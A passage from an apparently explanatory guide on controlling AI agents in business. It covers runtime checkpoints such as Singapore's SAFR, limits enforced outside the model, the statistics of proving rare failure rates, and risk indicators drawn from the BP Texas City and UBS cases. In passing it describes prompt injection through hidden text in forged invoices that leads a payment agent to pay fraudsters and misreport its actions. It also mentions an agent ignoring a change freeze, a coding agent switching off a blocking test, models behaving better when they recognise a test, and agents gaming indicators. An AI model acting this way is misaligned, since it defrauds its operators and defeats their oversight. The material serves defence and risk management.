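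The response to an agent that goes outside its bounds is also graded. The software can restrict the agent's tools, put it in a safe mode or hand the task to a person. These options are more useful than a single off switch because staff hesitate less to take a step that leaves most payments running.

Szpruch and colleagues say that their design eliminates entire classes of failure. They support this with a worked example rather than a trial, and the claim is true only of failures that a rule can describe. Hidden text could still make the agent write a misleading memo that a tired manager approves. Some of their checks also compare a score with a threshold, such as a score for how far the agent's task agrees with verified knowledge. The comparison is exact, but the result is unreliable if the score is.

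### Singapore's checkpoint

On 3 July 2026 Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that eight companies helped develop it, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the paper is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what future guidance will require.

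Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes a four-part system for controlling what agents do. One part confirms which registered agent is making a request, and another holds the institution's rules. The third, the *disposition engine*, compares the proposed action with those rules. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it, or execute it and flag it for monitoring. The fourth part is a tamper-evident log that records the decision.

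Suppose the payment agent has read the forged invoice with hidden instructions and proposes to send $48,000 to the supplier's "new" account. The agent is registered and within its hourly and daily limits, and the amount is under $50,000. If the retailer has a rule about accounts that changed in the past month, the engine sends the payment to a clerk. If it doesn't, the engine makes the fraudulent payment and records it. SAFR describes where to enforce the rules, but the retailer still has to derive them from its risk appetite.

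Five factors help decide between the outcomes: how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive regulators are about it and how unusual it is. These factors come from *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), an article from a company that sells software for recording such requests. Boksic also reports that SAFR separates ordinary controls, such as exposure limits, from checks specific to AI, such as whether the agent's evidence is good enough. An exposure limit gives the same result every time, so the retailer can put it straight into its loss bound. The AI checks often give only a probability, and the retailer would have to measure how often each one fails.

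According to Fintech News Singapore, an institution can install the checkpoint by having the agent submit a record of what it intends to do, or by having a gateway intercept the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway looks safer because it checks the payment request itself, not the agent's account of it. According to Boksic, the white paper warns that a sophisticated prompt injection could make an agent submit a false but consistent account of its actions. But the payment request doesn't show whether the invoice behind it is genuine, so the gateway also has to check the supplier's details against a source that the agent did not provide.

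According to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that firms have already applied SAFR to payments, where agents carry out routine transactions within a preset mandate. This shows that firms can build the checkpoint, but not how many harmful actions it stops.

### Limits outside the model

The retailer could apply its $50,000 ceiling in two ways that look identical in a policy document. It could write in the agent's instructions that larger payments need approval, or it could have the bank reject larger payments from the agent's account.

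Szpruch and colleagues call limits of the first kind "advisory" because they work only if the model follows them. Replit's coding agent did not follow its user's instruction to freeze all changes. The retailer already has a similar weakness because its agent selects which payments the clerk sees. If the payment software selected them instead, an attacker who hid text in an invoice would have to deceive the clerk as well as the agent.

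Adding a second model to check the first helps less than it seems to. Szpruch and colleagues argue that such a checker judges whether an answer looks reasonable, so it tends to miss the first model's plausible-sounding mistakes. It can still give a useful warning, but they would not let it authorize a payment.

A limit is outside the model only if the agent cannot change it. The retailer's coding agents can release changes to live systems, and in the loss-of-control example one of them switched off a test that was blocking it. If the payment limit is in code that those agents can edit, they could remove it just as easily. The bank or a separate team should control the limit, for the same reason that a broker's customers are not allowed to control the broker's limits.

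Instructions are still worth writing because they can cover requirements that no payment rule can express, such as "do not mislead customers about their right to a refund", and a model that usually follows them will fail less often. But the retailer has to estimate the failure rate from tests, and it needs an enforced limit to reduce how much each failure can cost. Szpruch and colleagues advise treating any control that software cannot strictly enforce as non-binding, and counting the risk that remains. If the $50,000 ceiling exists only in the agent's instructions, *a* in the retailer's bound is the full balance of the bank account.

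## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

The largest item in the retailer's loss model rests on a guess that its coding agents make one destructive change every ten years. The head of engineering might defend the guess by pointing out that the agents have worked for a year without making one. To judge this defence, the board needs to know how many changes the agents would have to make without a destructive one to support a rate of one in 500,000 changes.

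### The rule of three

Suppose that every change has the same chance *p* of being destructive, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean changes in a row is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The higher *p* is, the less likely such a record becomes. Statisticians usually rule out any *p* that would produce the record less than 5 percent of the time, so the highest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

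*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, the 95 percent upper bound on a failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule to plan its tests. To claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1 percent of runs, the testers need a few hundred runs without damage.

The retailer needs 1.5 million clean changes to show that its coding agents make at most one destructive change in 500,000. At 50,000 changes a year, that takes 30 years. One clean year gives an upper bound of 3 in 50,000, which is consistent with up to three destructive changes a year, and these would cost $12.3 million on average.

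A clean year is weak evidence about the true frequency of destructive changes. The bound of three a year is not an estimate and does not mean that three are likely. A clean year would happen 90 percent of the time if the true frequency were 0.1 a year, and 82 percent of the time if it were 0.2. The retailer is within its appetite at 0.1 and outside it at 0.2, and the clean year barely helps the board tell which is true.

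Thirty years is enough only if the agents make no destructive changes in that time. If they make one, the retailer needs about 47 years of changes to support the same claim. Agents whose true rate is exactly one in 500,000 have only a 5 percent chance of going 30 years without a destructive change, so agents have to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing.

Engineers can invalidate the calculation by restarting the count after every failure. The new count is valid if their repairs work, but if the repairs do nothing, the engineers will eventually get a long clean run by luck.

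Common failures are much easier to rule out than rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to reject a harm rate of 1 percent. Kaur also audited eight sets of safety tests and concluded that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

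### Earlier results on software and self-driving cars

Aviation engineers faced this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy continuously would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

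Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for a time *t* without failing, should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* without failing. More generally, the chance of surviving a further time *s* is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After one clean year, this observer would give the retailer's coding agents an even chance of a clean second year. The loss model gives them a 90 percent chance of a clean year, which the observer would accept only after nine clean years.

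Finding and fixing faults does not remove the need for long testing, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first and later fixes improve reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars really were 20 percent safer than human drivers, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to show it.

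Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and the same fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate by driving for two months without an injury. A company can therefore learn a lot about its minor failures while learning almost nothing about its worst ones. Minor failures are a reliable guide to severe ones only if both have the same causes, and the retailer's wrong refunds and destructive changes have different causes.

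Agents have one advantage over cars in that a company can run them quickly in simulation. If the retailer ran 5,000 simulated changes a day, it would reach 1.5 million in 300 days. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. But they warned that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the program that judges the results can be trusted. For example, if the retailer's test system has no customer database, its agents can pass all 1.5 million tests without having a chance to delete one.

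### How other evidence can shorten the test

Suppose similar companies have released 1.2 million changes from the same kind of agent, none of them destructive. If the retailer counts these as its own, it needs only 300,000 more, which takes six years instead of thirty.

To do this, it must assume that the other companies' agents have similar permissions, do similar work and pass through similar checks. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They also show that a good track record is weak evidence. If a team has built eight systems that all met their targets, and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that the ninth will meet its target is 9 in 10. That falls far short of evidence for a failure rate of one in 500,000.

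Breaking the failure into steps is often more useful. A destructive change reaches the live systems only if an agent proposes it and the automated tests miss it. Suppose the logs show that the tests block about ten destructive changes a year. If the tests miss no more than 1 percent, at most about 0.1 a year get through, which is the rate used in the loss model. The engineers can check the 1 percent figure with a seeded test. By the rule of three, they have to plant 300 destructive changes and the automated tests have to catch them all, which might take a week.

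The shortcut depends on the planted changes being as hard to catch as the real ones. If the agents' worst mistakes are of a kind the engineers did not think to plant, the tests may miss most of them. Butler and Finelli show how much such an assumption can matter. They imagine a system that runs three separately written programs once a second and uses the majority result. Each program fails once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Proving independence by experiment would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

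### What breaks the calculation for agents

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but tests of agents are often near-copies of one another. Suppose an engineer writes 100 tasks and has a language model reword each one 100 times. If an agent handles all versions of a task alike, the 10,000 results provide only as much evidence as 100 independent trials, so zero failures gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the failure rate instead of 0.03 percent.

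Published results can be hard to interpret because developers count them in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers had reported. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's figure counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Google's report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. A reported "0%" without the number of trials is even weaker evidence, since it could mean none in 20 or, after rounding, four in 1,000.

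Live work also differs from test work. Suppose only database changes can be destructive, and they make up 2 percent of the retailer's tests but 10 percent of its live changes. The live failure rate could then be five times the bound from the tests. To correct for this, the engineers need to know both percentages so they can give the database tests more weight, but reweighting cannot account for kinds of live tasks that the tests left out.

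*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for putting an upper bound on the chance that the next test session will contain a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. The idea comes from ecology, where a researcher who keeps finding new species can infer that many remain. The bound stays valid even if testers check it after every session and stop when it is low enough, a practice that would invalidate simpler methods.

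They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure, many of them presumably minor. They needed about 3,000 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure per session was below 10 percent. The retailer could use this method to decide when its engineers have stopped learning from a round of tests, but 10 percent is far higher than one in 500,000.

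The calculation is even less reliable against attackers, because they choose their inputs. Three hundred clean tests with last year's forged invoices provide little evidence about a trick that a criminal invents this year, and a criminal who finds one that works will use it again. Tests by skilled attackers are therefore much more informative than random ones. In an illustration from Kaur, a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent. One failed attempt by this team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark would provide about a rare harm. But a team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

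It also matters how much progress an attacker keeps after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten tests at each stage. They calculate that the agent could make 169 attempts before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The retailer's forger is closer to the second case, because once the payment agent has replaced a supplier's bank details, the forger can try one invoice after another without repeating that step.

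A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, in which case even a perfectly representative set of tasks would give too low a failure rate.

### What a model update does to old evidence

Suppose the retailer's supplier updates the shared model every three months, and the coding agents release 12,500 changes between updates. If the engineers count only changes made with the current version, a perfect record gives a bound of 3 in 12,500, or 12 destructive changes a year. The bound can't fall below that, because the count restarts with each update.

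Throwing away all the old evidence after an update is too strict if the new version mostly behaves like the old one, but assuming that the update is an improvement is too lenient. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, propose a way to decide which of an old model's records still apply to a new one. The company gives the new model the inputs from its old logs and compares the two models' actions. If they act identically throughout, the recorded outcome still applies, as long as nothing else, such as the tools or the users' requests, has changed. If they differ, the company cannot tell from the log what would have happened next. It then has to restore the system to that point and run the new model from there, find similar cases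 in the log, or assume the worst.

If the new model matched the old one in 98 percent of the retailer's logged changes, the engineers could concentrate on the other 2 percent, or 1,000 changes from a year's logs. They should not conclude that the update added little risk, since any new danger would be in that 2 percent. The method also works less well for long tasks, because each step is a chance for the two versions to differ.

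### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When an agent passes its tests, some of its successes are closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that have not happened yet. They estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test question. That probability might be one in a thousand for one question and one in a billion for another, even though the model answered both safely in the test.

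They then take the ten questions with the highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. Extending that line gives a forecast for the riskiest question in a much larger set than anyone has tested.

One forecasting method used 900 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In a wider set of experiments, the method underestimated the risk of the riskiest question 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. The experiments covered only deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, with questions of the same kind and attackers who did not adapt.

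The retailer could run 1,000 typical change requests many times each and forecast the risk from a year's 50,000 requests. This fiftyfold extrapolation is well within the range that Jones and colleagues tried. But if the forecast were 0.1 destructive changes a year and could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1, too wide a range to show whether the retailer is within its risk appetite. The forecast would be more useful for finding the riskiest requests, which the engineers could send to a person.

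Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later found a serious weakness in the method. They used it to forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word when given real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They show that this happens when live use includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that is missing from the test, because the line then describes only the ordinary inputs.

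Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the models riskier. A company that rents its model would usually need the supplier to do this training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a different problem, the need to run each question so many times. Its method samples harmful answers more often than they would naturally occur, then corrects for the oversampling.

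When a behavior is common enough to count, realistically simulating deployment may work better than extrapolation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5 series would misbehave in use, generally to within a factor of two to five of the rates later observed. That is accurate enough to show whether a problem is growing, but too imprecise to tell whether the retailer's coding agents are within the appetite.

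### Measured, bounded and judged figures

The retailer's board should be able to see which of its figures are based on evidence, and three labels are enough to show this. A figure is *measured* if the company has counted enough failures, or enough trials without a failure, to support it. It is *bounded* if an enforced limit keeps the loss below that figure however often the agent fails. Any other figure is *judged*, even if it came from a simulation.

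| Figure | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of refund decisions are wrong | Reviewers check a random 19,200 decisions | Measured |
| Safeguards stop 95% of forged invoices | Staff plant 480 forgeries over a year | Measured, for known kinds of forgery |
| 40 forged invoices arrive each year | Attempts that staff noticed | Judged |
| The payment agent can send at most $1 million in 24 hours | The bank rejects anything above the cap | Bounded |
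| Coding agents make 0.1 destructive changes a year | One clean year, which rules out only rates above three a year | Judged |
| A faulty update hits all the agents in 2% of years | Engineers' opinion | Judged |

Kalra and Paddock calculate that a tester needs about 96 errors to estimate a rate to within 20 percent. The refund sample is large enough to contain that many, and it covers less than four days of decisions. Reaching the same precision for destructive changes would take 960 years.

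The company should record the number of trials, the date and the model version with each measured figure. When the supplier updates the model, the company should change the label back to "judged" until it has repeated the test or checked which old results still apply. It should give a judged figure as a range, such as 0.05 to 0.2 destructive changes a year, and note in the appetite statement if any part of that range would breach a limit.

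The board can also refuse to rely on very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection has to get it from separate safety systems.

The retailer could adopt a similar rule and assume one destructive change a year, which three years without one would support if the model stayed the same. To keep the expected loss from these changes at $411,000 a year, the engineers would then have to cut the average cost of a destructive change from $4.1 million to $411,000, for example with backups that the agents cannot delete. They could practice restoring the backups every week, whereas testing a failure rate of one in 500,000 would take longer than any model stays in use.

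## How to tell whether an indicator tracks the risk

Three of the figures in the retailer's loss model are judgments, and no test will settle them before the supplier next changes the AI model, so managers have to rely on key risk indicators and key control indicators to show whether the agents are becoming more dangerous. A steady indicator can mean that the risk is steady or that the indicator is unrelated to the risk. The retailer needs a way to tell which before it reports the indicator to the board.

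### Six questions

Suppose the head of customer service proposes an indicator for the refund agents: the share of refunds for which no returned item reached the warehouse. The risk department can ask six questions to decide whether to accept it.

1. Does a causal path link the indicator to the harm? Somebody should be able to point to the step in a written scenario that the indicator measures. If nobody can, the company should reject it.
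2. Did it move before known incidents? The company can check its past incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused a loss but for a safeguard or luck. An indicator that looked healthy before all of them should go. If there have been too few to judge, the question stays open.
3. Does it move when somebody plants a fault? If a seeded test leaves the number unchanged, the company should repair the indicator or reject it.
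4. Can staff, or the agent itself, improve the number without reducing the risk? If so, no bonus and no increase in an agent's authority should depend on that number alone.
5. What share of the activity does it cover? The company should report this share next to the indicator, by value as well as by count.
6. Does it warn early enough? Staff need time to notice the change and act before the loss. If they won't have it, the indicator only records losses, and the company needs an automatic limit to prevent them.

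The refund indicator does well on the causal path because unmatched refunds rise in the courier failure, where the agents mistake a printed label for a returned parcel. If the retailer has changed couriers before, it can check whether unmatched refunds rose then. It can also test the indicator by creating 50 dummy orders, each with a printed label but no parcel. Every refund the agents pay on these orders should appear in the next morning's list.

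The indicator is easier to manipulate than it looks. A warehouse supervisor who wants a shorter list could mark missing items as received. The agents could also shorten it by approving more claims as "damaged, no return needed", which leaves no item to match. Engineers could cause this unintentionally by adjusting the agents until the list gets shorter. If 40 percent of refunds need no return, the indicator covers only the other 60 percent.

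The warning time depends on how often the warehouse compares refunds with stock. A monthly comparison would come too late to prevent most of the loss. If the comparison is daily, the retailer should accept the indicator and state which refunds it covers. The retailer should also find another check for refunds that don't require a return.

### Goodhart's law

The supervisor who marks missing items as received is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. An indicator often tracks a risk only because of how people happen to work. Once their pay depends on the indicator, they look for the easiest way to improve it, which may not reduce the risk. Similarly, a coding agent told to keep every automated test passing can fix the code or switch off the failing test, and the pass rate looks the same either way.

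Targets can still be worth setting. At BP's Texas City refinery, the completion rate for actions meant to prevent fires and explosions fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that a manager there linked the fall to BP's decision in 2003 to drop the measure from its bonus formula. The bonus had apparently influenced what staff did, but the completion rate cannot show whether they were removing hazards or only marking actions as complete.

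A target works best when the easiest way to meet it is to reduce the risk. Seeded tests nearly meet this condition if staff cannot recognize them. For example, a clerk who earns a bonus for catching forged invoices has to check every invoice if the planted ones look like the rest. The clerk could also earn the bonus by rejecting anything slightly odd, so the retailer should also count the genuine invoices that the clerk rejects.

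### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a stack open to the air and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business.

An independent panel that BP set up after the explosion, led by James Baker, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Most injuries at a refinery come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, whereas explosions come from problems such as corrosion, leaks and faulty instruments. Explosions are also so rare that they add nothing to the injury rate in a normal year.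 The injury rate therefore doesn't track the causal path to an explosion, although it remains a reasonable measure of how well a refinery prevents falls.

BP also had a better indicator, the number of leaks at its Texas City refinery, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The Chemical Safety Board says this number was "tracked but not managed". BP executives considered intervening further at the refinery, but held back because the injury rate had improved.

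The refinery's computers held a more specific warning. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the same tower rose above the range of its level gauge in more than three quarters of startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the stored data. A count of these startups would have done well on causal path and warning time. But the investigators knew which tower to look at. The managers, who had a whole refinery to watch, would have had to choose the indicator from a written scenario of a tower overfilling, and they had dismissed that scenario as not credible.

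The US workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake. According to CBS News, the Chemical Safety Board found that the regulator had concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and so paid less attention to rare catastrophes. The regulator had made only one planned inspection of the refinery's protections against such catastrophes, in 1998.

Even an indicator that is causally linked to the risk can mislead. A refinery that misses inspections is more likely to miss corrosion, so it makes sense to count overdue inspections. BP's Cherry Point refinery reported almost no overdue inspections. The Baker panel concluded that the low count did not reflect conditions there, because its consultants had found problems with how the refinery set inspection intervals and tracked the work. A site can reduce its overdue count by allowing more time between inspections.

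### Leading and lagging indicators

The Baker panel recommended using two kinds of indicator together. A *leading indicator* is a routine check that a safeguard is working. A *lagging indicator* counts the times a safeguard failed, including failures that caused no harm. The Health and Safety Executive's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from the UK's workplace safety regulator, explains how to choose them. The regulator wrote it after accidents at another BP site, Grangemouth in Scotland, where investigators had already criticized the company's reliance on injury figures.

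A company following the guide starts with an accident scenario, lists the safeguards against it, and gives each important safeguard at least one leading and one lagging indicator. For the retailer's clerk, the leading indicator could be the share of planted forgeries the clerk catches. The lagging indicator could be the number of real forgeries the clerk approved, including any the bank then stopped. Senior managers, not the person responsible for the safeguard, decide how far a leading indicator may slip before somebody has to tell them.

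Leading and lagging indicators are most informative together when one is good and the other is bad. If the leading indicator is good and the lagging one is bad, the safeguard probably doesn't work. If the leading indicator is bad and the lagging one is good, the guide suggests the company is measuring the wrong thing. It gives the example of a site that counts how many staff have finished induction training, when safety depends on their skill at one particular task.

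The second rule is risky for rare failures. If the retailer's automated tests became half as effective, its coding agents would make twice as many destructive changes, but most years would still pass without one. A manager who followed the rule might then discard a leading indicator that had correctly shown the increase in risk. For rare failures, the retailer should give more weight to a seeded test than to a year without incidents.

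The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) describes a later industry standard, published in 2010, that set common definitions and sorted indicators into four tiers, two suitable for nationwide public reporting and two for use inside a plant. Without common definitions, BP could not compare even its own refineries. Some counted a whole piping system as one overdue inspection, while others counted each point where they measured the pipe's thickness, and one system could have hundreds of points. A company that compares its departments' agents will have the same problem if one department counts a failed task as one incident and another counts every wrong step.

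### Value-at-risk before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks measured their risks in far more detail than BP did, but still missed the largest ones. Their main tool was *value-at-risk*, an estimate of the loss that a bank's trading should not exceed on, for example, 99 days out of 100. They usually calculated it from past price movements.

*The Turner Review* (2009), a UK study of the crisis, explains why this failed. Many banks used only about a year of data, so a calm year produced a low figure, which encouraged them to take larger positions. If confidence broke, they would all try to sell at once. The models assumed that a bank's own trades did not move the market, so they could not represent the effect of such a sell-off. The danger could therefore be greatest when measured risk was lowest. The review says the mathematics gave "false assurance" that managers could ignore plainer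 signs, such as rapid growth in lending.

A risk report can leave out a large exposure. The Swiss bank UBS held about $50 billion of the safest slices of mortgage-backed investments. Because they had the highest credit rating, the bank treated them as adding nothing to value-at-risk, and they dropped out of key internal reports. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), these holdings then cost UBS about $21.7 billion, about half of its $42.8 billion in write-downs.

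Reports to senior managers also left out mortgage positions that the bank had hedged, even though some hedges covered losses only up to 2 to 4 percent of a position's value. A $1 billion position with such a hedge would not have appeared in the reports, but a 20 percent fall in its value would still have cost the bank at least $160 million.

UBS tested its positions against hypothetical market shocks, the closest equivalent, for a bank's risk model, to planting a fault. But it had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Its value-at-risk figures and stress tests relied on the same optimistic assumptions about highly rated mortgage securities, so agreement between them was weak evidence that either was right. The retailer has a similar problem if it monitors both complaints and refund disputes, because both depend on a customer noticing a loss. One is therefore a poor check on the other.

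The commission thought a cap on the total size of the positions would have offset the weakness, but most business lines had none. Such a cap is crude because it treats safe and dangerous investments alike, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which is which. The retailer could report the total value of payments that no person reviewed alongside the number of frauds its clerk found. A fraud that looks routine to the agent never reaches the clerk, so it would be missing from the fraud count, but the payment would still be included in the unreviewed total.

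Bookstaber (2009) told the US Congress that value-at-risk cannot measure the risk of a crisis but is still useful. A bank can use it for ordinary trading days, as long as nobody treats it as the most the bank could lose.

### Applying the questions to common measures

Companies that oversee AI often report how many policies they wrote or staff they trained. These numbers are easy to collect and usually improve every quarter. Many companies also report a *maturity score*, which rates how well developed their procedures are, often from 1 to 5. All the measures in the table have some use, but each must be changed before it can show whether the agents' risk is rising.

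| Measure | Why it may not track the risk | What it is still good for | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies completed | A written limit may not stop anything | Finding activities that have no rules | Attempt forbidden actions in a test system and count how many the limits stop |
| Staff trained | Attendance does not show that staff can spot a harmful action | Finding supervisors who are not ready | Plant faults after the course and report the share that staff catch |
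| Share of agents inventoried | Nobody knows how many agents are missing from the list | Assigning owners and retiring old agents | Estimate the missing agents from an independent search |
| Actions blocked | The count rises with more attacks, better blocking or stricter rules | Noticing a sudden change | Report the share of planted attacks blocked, and the genuine actions blocked by mistake |
| Average accuracy | A $40 error counts the same as a $50,000 one | Budgeting for small, frequent errors | Weight errors by cost and report the worst kind of task separately |
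| Maturity scores | They rate procedures rather than results, and an average hides the weakest | Planning improvements | Require test results for each level and report the lowest score |
| Incident counts | The count falls when detection gets worse | Learning from individual incidents | Estimate the detection rate with planted faults |

A checklist can be complete even when the work was not done. Before the Texas City explosion, staff checked off critical startup steps they had not carried out and marked an outdated startup procedure as current. A report based on that paperwork would have shown the steps as complete and the procedure as up to date.

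The number of agents in an inventory should be compared with an estimate of how many the organization has. Suppose a bank lists 300 agents, and a separate search of its login records finds 40, of which 30 are on the list. If those 40 are typical, the list covers about 75 percent of the bank's agents, and the total is about 400. The 75 percent estimate is too high if agents that are easy to find in the login records are also more likely to be on the list. The bank should also check the permissions of the ten missing agents, because one that can send payments poses more risk than nine that summarize meetings.

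Accuracy is a poor indicator of risk when errors are rare and expensive. If the retailer's payment agent pays two forged invoices among 20,000 payments, it is 99.99 percent accurate. If it pays twenty, its accuracy falls only to 99.9 percent, but the loss is ten times as large.

A count of blocked actions can hide an even larger change. In the retailer's model, 40 forgeries arrive in a year, and the safeguards block 38 of them (95 percent) while the agent pays two. If 60 arrive the next year and the safeguards block only 65 percent, they block 39 and the agent pays 21. The number blocked rises by only one, but the loss passes $1 million, more than the board allows for all the agents together.

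### Why fewer incidents can mean worse detection

An incident count has the same weakness, because the company can count only what it detects:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected

| | Actual incidents | Share detected | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Second year | 60 | 25% | 15 |

The board would see a 25 percent improvement even though incidents had risen by half. Detection could get worse for ordinary reasons, such as the company deploying more agents without hiring more reviewers, or a department losing part of its bonus for each incident it reports.

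BP had the second kind of problem. A 2005 business plan for Texas City warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences." Eight earlier incidents had involved the disposal system from which the liquid escaped in the explosion. BP's databases omitted three of them, and the company had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

To correct the count, the company has to estimate the share of incidents it detects. In the second year, staff could plant 100 harmless faults in the agents' work and see how many the usual checks find. If the checks find 25, the company would estimate that its 15 reports represent about 60 real incidents. The estimate is rough, because the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 34 percent, which would mean 44 to 85 incidents. It also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to detect as the real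 ones. Even so, it would give the board reason not to treat the fall from 20 reports to 15 as good news.

When a company makes incidents easier to report, its incident count should rise at first, so a manager who expects praise for a low count has a reason to resist the change. The board can instead judge managers on how quickly they report incidents and fix the causes, and use seeded tests to check that they are still finding incidents.

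Indicators can also stop tracking the risk over time. The Health and Safety Executive advises companies to review the whole set every few years, because new processes and staff losses can make old indicators meaningless. That is too infrequent for the retailer, whose supplier updates the model every three months. The retailer should repeat the planted-fault check on its most important indicators after each update, even if none of them has changed.

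## Indicators of loss of control

Loss of control includes the operators' failure to notice, stop or reverse what an agent does, so it depends on them as well as on the agent. Suppliers publish many figures on how their models perform, but these don't cover the operators, so a company also has to measure what its own agents attempt and how well its staff and software catch those attempts.

### Capability scores and task length

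METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of what agents can do. It estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, and Anthropic has since released more capable models.

METR's five-hour figure measures how hard a task is for a person, in tests where nobody intervenes and nothing real is at stake. It isn't directly comparable with how long agents work unsupervised in actual use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

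Task length affects how bad a failure could be, because an agent that can finish longer tasks can also complete a longer series of unauthorized steps. But it doesn't measure how likely the agent is to take those steps. If the supplier's next model can finish tasks twice as long, the retailer's coding agents might switch off tests more often, less often or as often as before. The retailer can still use task length to decide when to repeat its other tests of the agents, such as whenever a new model passes a set level.

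A capability score also does not measure changes in how people use an agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, rising steadily rather than jumping when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic suggests that users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product was improving.

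### Reliability over repeated runs

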